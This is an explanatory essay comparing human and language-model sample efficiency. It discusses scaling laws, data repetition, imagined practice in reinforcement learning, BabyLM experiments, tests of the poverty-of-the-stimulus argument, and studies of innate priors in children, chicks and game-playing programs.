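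Comparisons between brains also suggest that size doesn't explain why people learn from so little data. In the formula, halving the number of synapses would raise the predicted loss by less than 0.002, which fits the fact that people who lose half of their brain early in childhood can still develop remarkably well. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, which would also hardly change the predicted loss, yet chimpanzees do not pick up a language by hearing it. Something other than the number of synapses must explain why people do.

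### Getting more from the same text

The Chinchilla law assumes that a model sees each piece of text only once, while people can return to a memory many times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes an earlier finding that up to four passes over the same data are nearly as useful as new data, after which the benefit fades. If four passes over 200 million tokens counted as 800 million new tokens, the predicted loss for the brain-sized network would fall from about 3.6 to 3.0. Qin and colleagues found that the benefit of repetition has a ceiling, which larger models reach sooner at a given ratio of tokens to parameters.

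Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text, almost exactly Patel's figure for a person. With ordinary training, too many passes or too many parameters made the models overfit, and the best loss was 3.75. The researchers then used a penalty on large weights up to 30 times stronger than usual. Larger models now did better, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters, and extending the trend to infinite size gave an estimated loss of 3.43. The ordinary method would need 2.29 times as much data to match this.

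Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models reduced the loss further. The extrapolated loss for infinitely many models of infinite size was 3.17, equivalent to training on 5.17 times as much data. In an actual test, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each performed as though they had 3.75 times as much data. These losses are not directly comparable with those from the Chinchilla law because the text was different. But the experiment used an amount of data suited to the comparison with people, and it also suggests that greater size can provide only a small fraction of the data savings that people achieve.

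A learner might also learn more from a text by thinking it over. In Kim, Kotha and colleagues' *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a second model rewrote each document up to 32 times or added explanations between its parts. Adding this material to the original 200 million tokens had the same effect as training on 1.48 to 1.80 times as much data. The second model had trained on a vast amount of text, so some of the benefit may have come from knowledge not in the original documents.

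These methods might improve a good deal, because developers have had little reason to save data until recently. Kim and colleagues (2025) estimate that each year the supply of web text grows by only 3%, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. But known methods reduce the data needed by a factor of about ten at most, and the gap between people and language models is a factor of at least 50,000.

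### Is predicting text a fair test?

The Chinchilla calculation estimates how much data a network needs to predict text as well as a large model does, but people cannot predict text that well either. A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's essay pointed out that people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next token. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to be better at this than people. A person's sample efficiency must therefore come from learning what matters for other tasks, without learning to predict every detail of a web page. A brain-sized network with a loss of 3.6 might be much less capable than a person, but the loss alone does not prove that it is.

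The reader suggested in-context learning, or learning from a prompt, as a fairer comparison. A pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once, and researchers have tested whether models can learn to translate a language from a single grammar book. An adult who learns a new tool also relies on years of earlier learning. When the model and the person both start with relevant knowledge, the model can look about as efficient as the person.

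Patel replies that pretrained models still need a great deal of data for each new skill. To teach a model to edit documents or draft legal filings, companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. During reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person can learn a new programming language with far less teaching. This is a serious objection to the idea that pretraining just makes up for evolution and childhood, because models need this extra data after pretraining.

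But companies may use far more data than a model needs. Kim and colleagues trained eight versions of a pretrained model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, making several passes over it, and averaged their predictions. Together, the eight versions did slightly better on mathematics tests than an ordinary model trained on 73 billion tokens. Companies also want a skill to work reliably for millions of users, which is a higher standard than most people meet after a short course. In-context learning is much faster than training but usually temporary. People can learn quickly and remember what they learned, while current models struggle to do both.

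Another reader argued that a small improvement in loss could suddenly improve a network's abilities, including its ability to learn new things quickly. This is possible, so a factor of 10 in pretraining data is not a strict limit on how much size can help later learning. The argument is weaker for a network restricted to 200 million tokens, because its predicted loss is worse than that of many existing small models.

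### Learning from imagined experience

People may also need less data because they can learn from events they only imagine. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent first learns to predict how its actions change the world. It can then practise on predicted events, so each real experience supports many imagined ones. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar, which did not use this method, learned from about 18 years of human games and then played about 13,300 years' worth against itself.

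Dreamer 4, a system that Danijar Hafner and colleagues released in 2025, shows how much practice in simulation can reduce the need for real experience. It learned to predict what happens in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then learned to find diamonds, which takes thousands of steps, by practising in its own simulation without ever playing the real game. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. In another experiment, it learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included records of the player's keyboard and mouse.

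EfficientZero V2, from 2024, combines a similar model with a search through possible future moves. After the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15 of them. It did very badly on some games that reward the player only after long exploration, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 points and the human player scored 70,000. Imagined practice can therefore help an artificial network learn simple games about as fast as a person does, but it is less useful when the agent has not yet found what earns a reward.

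The brain has something similar in the hippocampus, which replays patterns of activity from earlier experience. Byrnes accepts that model-based learning is important, but he objects to leaving replay out of the count of training data. The chess program AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important. He also argues that people pay little attention to the outside world while daydreaming, so replay takes the place of new data instead of adding to it. That argument is weaker for sleep, when the senses supply little data anyway. One reader suggested that the brain might unconsciously run many simulations much faster than real time, which Byrnes did not find plausible.

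### Does the brain use a different algorithm?

Byrnes thinks it is wrong to describe the brain as an enormous language model whose size makes it efficient, though he agrees that the description is coherent. He argues that the brain keeps learning throughout life and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He also doubts that people learn by true imitation, as a language model does when it is trained to reproduce text. He expects researchers to find a much more efficient algorithm, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a system with human-level intelligence.

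Byrnes uses driving as one example. He accepts that comparing a teenager's few dozen hours of practice with a car company's entire dataset is unfair, because the teenager has years of other experience. But he points out that no existing general algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Defenders of the size explanation reply that a much larger version of a system like EfficientZero V2 might manage it, given a few years of varied driving experience and some improvements in how it learns. That version would need over 1,000 times as much memory as a Tesla's onboard computer. Nobody has done the experiment at that scale, so both sides are guessing about the result.

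If the brain uses a different algorithm, the Chinchilla law is the wrong formula for it, since the law's constants describe transformers trained in a particular way. This is what Patel means when he says that humans are on a different scaling curve. The algorithm wouldn't have to be very exotic. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, strengthening the penalty on large weights was enough to change how loss fell with model size.

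*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests that size could matter after all if the brain makes very large changes to a vastly oversized network, using a small but varied set of experiences. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and memorise little, but could eventually reach a solution that generalises much better than those of current models. The essay proposes testing this by training networks with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, but considers the idea unlikely. Kim and colleagues' results offer it only mild support. Stronger regularisation allowed larger models to keep improving on 200 million tokens, but the trend levelled off at a loss of 3.43, far above the roughly 1.9 that the researchers predict for unlimited data.

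## Which built-in biases help a network learn from what a child receives?

Built-in biases might explain why people learn from so little data, if the brain's size does not. Researchers can test this by keeping a network's training data close to what a child receives and varying what they build in. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that inductive bias dominates in a language model trained on so little data. The effects of architecture, training method and starting weights should therefore be easier to see in such a model than in one trained on trillions of tokens.

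### Language models trained on 100 million words or fewer

Many experiments of this kind come from BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track. For comparison, a child has heard about 50 million words by age five, according to the figure used in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The organisers provide a collection of conversations with children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants can choose other text. Since 2025 the rules have allowed only about ten passes over the data.

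For *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) trained two earlier designs on the standard collection and compared the 2025 entries with them. The earlier designs were GPT-2, an ordinary small transformer, and GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 round. The table shows average scores on a set of language tests.

| Training text | GPT-2 | Best GPT-BERT version | Winning 2025 entry |
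|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 49.1 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| 100 million words | 55.4 | 63.0 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT scored higher with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. On these tests, a better design was worth more than ten times as much data. (The organisers meant GPT-2 as a plain baseline, so careful tuning would probably narrow the gap.)

GPT-BERT learns partly by predicting the next token, as GPT-2 always does, and partly by filling in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. Different tokens can be hidden on each pass, so the model gets new predictions to make from the same sentence. This may be one reason that filling in hidden tokens suits small datasets. The 2025 winners also changed the objective. The best entry with 10 million words focused on hiding the tokens that the model was predicting worst. The best with 100 million was a diffusion model, which learns to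 restore text with many missing tokens, but no new entry at 100 million words beat GPT-BERT.

In February, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 round would add a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. Edman and Fraser (2026) led that track when they submitted their paper, *Qwenfant*, scoring 11 points above their baseline. They used a larger model that reads single characters instead of word pieces, and they had a large language model summarise and translate the training text. The large language model had trained on far more text than a child hears, so some of its knowledge may have entered the data even though the word count stayed within the limit.

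Two English entries from 2026 built in more specific assumptions. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), part of the network handles relations between words separately from the words' own content. Trained on 100 million words, it beat GPT-2 on eight of nine tests. It also had the track's highest score for basic knowledge of the world, but that was only 59.5% on a test where guessing gives 50%. The entry used a different training algorithm as well, so the comparison with GPT-2 does not isolate the effect of the relational design. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reuses the same layers several times, much as a convolutional network reuses one filter across an image. With 12 million parameters and 10 million words of training text, it scored 71.2% on grammar, compared with 65.2% for a GPT-2 ten times its size, but GPT-2 had a slightly higher overall score.

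The grammar test in these comparisons is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "these dogs bark" and "these dogs barks." A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-BERT scores at best 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million, while individual people score about 90%. These models learn most of their grammar from the first 10 million words.

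Another BabyLM test measures inductive bias in the narrow sense. The model is trained on examples that fit two rules at once, such as a superficial one (the word "the" comes before "a") and a grammatical one (the main verb ends in "-ing"). Its responses to new sentences then show which rule it learned. In the first round, the winning model trained on 100 million words was weakly biased toward grammatical rules, but most entries were biased toward superficial ones. A model can therefore do well on BLiMP without the bias that would make grammar easy to learn.

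### Why ordering the data helped little

Speech to children becomes more complex as they grow, so many entrants have tried curriculum learning, which presents data from easy to hard. It was the most popular approach in 2025. Bazin and colleagues describe attempts to order text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and depth of grammatical structure, but none brought consistent improvement. Methods that adapt to the model's progress, such as hiding the tokens it predicts worst, had a larger effect. A sentence that looks easy to a person may not be the most useful for a network at a given stage of training.

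Networks may also lose what they learn in an early stage. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* describes models that trained first on computer code or artificial patterns and then on English. Their performance on the earlier data began to fall as soon as the English started. Mixing a little of that data into every batch prevented this. Short English sentences resemble long ones more than code resembles English, so the loss should be smaller in an ordinary curriculum that moves from short sentences to long ones, but forgetting could still erase some of the curriculum's benefit.

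Changing the kind of text has not helped reliably either. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words from conversations with children or 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. They conclude that children and language models probably learn differently, since speech addressed to children seems to help children learn English. Children may benefit from things a transcript leaves out, such as who is talking and what they are pointing at.

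### Do children hear enough to learn grammar?

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to learn grammar without innate help, which is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues set out its steps in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026). The sentences a child hears are compatible with many different grammars, and nobody systematically tells the child which sentences are wrong. Children nevertheless arrive at the right grammar, so they must have biases that favour it. The argument's conclusion is that these biases are specific to language.

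Questions are the classic example. To turn "the boy who can swim will sing" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. A child might instead have learned to move the first auxiliary verb, which would give "can the boy who swim will sing?" Both rules work for simple sentences such as "the boy will sing", so a child can tell which is right only from more complicated questions. By one count, such questions make up less than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children.

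Children do need some bias, as the argument claims, because no learner can generalise without one. The claim that this bias has to be about language is disputed, and a general preference for simple or hierarchical rules might be enough. The evidence may also be less scarce than it sounds. At five words per sentence, 10 million words make two million sentences, and 0.1% of those would be 2,000 examples.

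Yang and colleagues tested the argument by training networks with no built-in knowledge of grammar on text that resembles what children hear. In one version, they removed every sentence that directly demonstrated the rules they were going to test. Besides questions, they tested three other phenomena:

- limits on what a question word can refer to, which rule out "who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
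- reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy said the girl likes herself", where "himself" would be wrong
- the contraction "wanna", which works in "when do you wanna laugh?" but not in "who do you wanna laugh?"

The table shows how often each model preferred the grammatical sentence. Guessing would give 50%. The 10-million-word models were trained on text with no direct evidence, while the 100-million-word model was trained on the full text. The five-word model is a statistical model that counts sequences of up to five words.

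| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10 million words | Five-word model, 10 million words | Transformer, 100 million words | Older children in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on question words | 68% | 58% | 82% | 78–93%, at ages 4–5 |
| Forming questions | 56% | 61% | 52% | 80%, at about 4½ to 6 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 53% | 45% | 73% | 89%, at 6 to 6½ |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 77% | 92% | – |

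With only 10 million words and no direct evidence, the transformer scored above chance on all four phenomena. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the input is rich enough to support learning without innate grammar. But the five-word model, which cannot represent the structure of a long sentence, did about as well as the transformer on "wanna" and better on questions. A score somewhat above chance may therefore reflect which words tend to occur together. Training the transformer on ten times as much text did not improve its score on questions.

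Models trained on much more text do better. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes, got 79% of the question pairs right, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% in every category. Networks without built-in grammar can learn these rules, but the ones tested so far need far more data than a child. Wilcox and other BabyLM organisers (2025) are more positive about the first round, which showed that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, although not by plausible human mechanisms. Bazin and colleagues argue that the BabyLM results do not support the claim that language models have refuted Chomsky's argument. They add that the results do not prove him right either, because a different general-purpose learner might succeed where transformers fail.

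Yang and colleagues also built three biases into small transformers, which they then trained on 10 million words. The first was in the starting weights. Before training on English, the model trained on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket was eventually closed, which might prepare it to connect distant parts of a sentence. The second guided the model's attention to follow each sentence's grammatical tree, which separate software produced. The third imitated a young child's limited memory by penalising attention to distant words. They multiplied the penalty by 0.6 after each training pass, so after ten passes it had 0.6% of its original strength. This third bias follows a hypothesis by the psychologist Elissa Newport that a small memory helps children by limiting them to short, manageable pieces of language.

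The grammatical trees improved scores on broad tests the most, and limited memory also helped. On the four phenomena from Chomsky's argument, the benefits were smaller and less consistent. Trees helped with questions and reflexive pronouns, while brackets combined with limited memory helped with the limits on question words. None of the biases made the models learn as efficiently as children. The trees contain a lot of information about English, because the software that produced them was trained on sentences that people had analysed by hand.

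### Putting a prior into the starting weights

Training on brackets gives a network some preference for matching structures, but nobody can predict exactly what that preference will be. McCoy and Griffiths instead started from an explicit prior in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2025).

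McCoy and Griffiths took their prior from a Bayesian model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible rule and updates it as examples arrive. Such models can learn from very few examples, but they are usually too restrictive to handle ordinary text. McCoy and Griffiths used the prior to generate many small artificial languages, such as one made up of the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They then used meta-learning to find starting weights from which a network could quickly learn a new language of this kind. The architecture stayed the same, so the prior was entirely in the starting weights.

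The resulting network could learn artificial languages from a few examples, like the Bayesian model, and could also learn from a large collection of English, like an ordinary network. It was better than a standard network at recursion, in which a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind, and at priming, in which a pattern becomes more likely just after it has occurred.

This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a network's starting weights can hold a prior that someone has written down. It also shows that a prior can be much smaller than the weights that carry it, because the network needs a full set of weights to use a short set of rules for building languages.

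### Video from children's head cameras

Children learn words while looking at the world, so researchers have also trained networks on video from a child's point of view. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of recordings from a camera one child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and two years. Their network learned to match what people said with what was in view at the time. It could then pick out the picture of a named object from a set of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, though the pictures came from the same child's recordings. The network had no built-in knowledge about words or objects, so some word meanings can be learned from simple associations.

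*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) sets up a challenge with much more data and a harder test. Entrants may train only on 863 hours of video from cameras worn by young children, equal to about 5% of a child's waking hours up to age four. The test has about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction. It uses only words from the training data, so models do not lose points for words they have never encountered.

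Lin and colleagues first measured how closely speech matched the picture. They used an existing network to score the similarity between each utterance and the image that accompanied it, then shuffled the images and scored them again. Their measure is 0 if real pairs are no more similar than shuffled ones, and 1 if the two sets of scores do not overlap. Captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and the children's recordings 0.01. People often talk to children about things that are out of view, such as where Daddy is or what happened yesterday. (The scoring network had trained on images from the web, so it may have missed some matches in shaky home video, but a second network also gave a very low score.)

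They then trained two standard kinds of model on similar amounts of each type of data. The models trained on captioned photographs came close to a well-known model trained on a huge collection from the web, but those trained on the children's recordings performed near chance. Since the amounts of data were similar, the main difficulty was working out which words went with which things.

Children must have some way of doing this that the models lack. They might follow a speaker's gaze, expect a new word to name a whole object, or ignore speech that does not fit what they see. A head camera records roughly which way a child is facing but not exactly where the child looks, and a model trained on the recording cannot reach for a toy or ask what it is called. The missing bias may therefore be in how children select their input more than in the architecture. The videos also come from about 30 children,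 so the models had to learn from many different homes, while a real child can learn the names of things in one.

### Chicks and networks with the same visual experience

Because chicks can walk on their first day and do not need a parent, researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they cannot do with a baby. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes experiments in which chicks hatched into chambers that contained a single virtual object. The chicks saw the object from a limited range of angles but could later recognise it from new ones.

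A chick that lives with an object for days sees it from many slightly different positions, so the contrast with networks that need thousands or millions of labelled photographs is smaller than it looks. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) made the comparison fairer by training convolutional networks on images from a simulated copy of the chamber. These networks could also recognise the object from new angles. Two years later, some of the same researchers got a similar result with vision transformers, which lack a convolutional network's built-in assumption of locality. The transformers learned to give similar representations to images that were close together in time, which is a useful bias because such images usually show the same object.

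In these experiments, the researchers collected the images for the networks. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) instead placed simulated animals in the virtual chambers, where they had to collect their own visual experience by moving around. The simulated animals came to prefer the object they had grown up with, much as chicks do when they imprint. But most of them recognised it only from familiar angles, while almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones.

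Together, these studies suggest that a fairly general network can learn to recognise one object from the images a chick sees. They do not support the idea that a chick needs a detailed innate model of objects for this task. The chicks' advantage may come from combining seeing, moving and deciding what to look at. Their visual systems are also active before hatching, and the machines in this experiment had no equivalent activity.

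### What people bring to a new game

Another approach is to remove the cues that human priors depend on. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) asked people to play a simple computer game and altered its appearance to hide different kinds of information, such as what an object was or whether things that looked alike behaved alike. With some of this information hidden, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of about 2. General expectations, such as that the screen contains distinct objects, were especially important.

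The slowdown shows how much faster people learn when the world matches their expectations, which an untrained network does not have.

In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built such expectations into a program. The program started with the assumptions that a game contained objects, that these affected each other according to simple physical rules, and that some might be agents with goals. It used these assumptions to write a model of each new game, tested the model through exploration, and planned its moves by simulating what would happen. It learned 90 games in the style of early Atari titles about as quickly as people did, usually within minutes of play.

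The experiment shows that a program with a suitable set of priors can learn simple games as quickly as people do, even without a brain-sized network. The games suited the program because their designers had built them from the kinds of objects and rules that it assumed. The right assumptions for legal work or conversation would be harder to write down.

Neither experiment shows where people's priors come from. Dubey and colleagues tested people who had spent years handling objects and had probably played other games. The expectation that objects exist could be innate, but the expectation that a key opens a door must be learned. Tsividis and colleagues wrote their assumptions by hand, so their experiment can't show whether people get them from evolution or childhood. Testing infants on a similar game would help to separate innate priors from learned ones, though even infants have had time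 to learn.

### A prior learned from patterns without language

The priors in these games were specific to a world of objects and agents. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried something much more abstract in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together at each step. One rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Lee and colleagues used 12 by 12 grids whose cells had ten possible states, and the rule for each grid was a tiny network with random weights.

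The researchers turned the history of each grid into a sequence of tokens and trained a transformer to predict the next one. Each sequence had a different rule, so the model could not memorise the answers and had to infer the rule from the earlier part of the sequence, then apply it. They discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, since these were too predictable. The model trained on 164 million tokens in at least 80,000 sequences before it began training on text, mathematics or code.

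This preparation made later training 1.3 to 1.6 times faster and reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 4–6% in the main experiments. It worked better than preparation with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The benefit was mostly in the attention layers, which determine what information each token receives from earlier ones. Models trained on the automata had 22 times as many attention units that detect earlier occurrences of the current pattern as untrained models had. These units are important for in-context learning, and Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary language models develop them only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than a child hears.

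Complex automata helped most before training on web text, and simpler, more compressible ones before training on code. This roughly matched how compressible the text and code were.

The prior is also compact. Each automaton's rule has only about 600 weights, which don't need to be stored because they are random. A program of probably a few kilobytes, plus a random seed, could regenerate all 164 million tokens. That program would be thousands of times smaller than the functional part of the human genome. The model's weights take up much more space, but the program and the training procedure together determine how they change. The waves in the retina before birth are a similarly compact source of training patterns.

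Researchers disagree about how much the patterns themselves contribute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reproduced one of the experiments and found that first training on 164 million tokens of automata data improved perplexity by 5.4%. In the same experiment, reducing the spread of the random values that represent each token at the start of training from 1 to 0.02 improved the model without automata by 9.0%, and the automata no longer gave any advantage. Lee and colleagues had compared their method with another improved initialisation and still found a benefit, but that control did not rule out the spread of the starting values as the explanation.

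The preparation still helped when language was scarce. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both automata and brackets improved on the best model without them, even after the researchers had chosen the best starting values for each. By a billion tokens, the benefit had disappeared. In a separate comparison with fixed computing power, using all of it on text was always at least as good as using some on preparation, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The first comparison is more relevant to a child, because patterned activity before birth does not use up any of the language the child will hear later.

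A useful prior can therefore fit in a few kilobytes, or even in a single number. But making training up to 1.6 times faster closes very little of a data gap of at least 50,000-fold. If innate biases explain most of that gap, they must suit the human world much better than biases based on brackets or automata, and they probably take more of the genome to describe.
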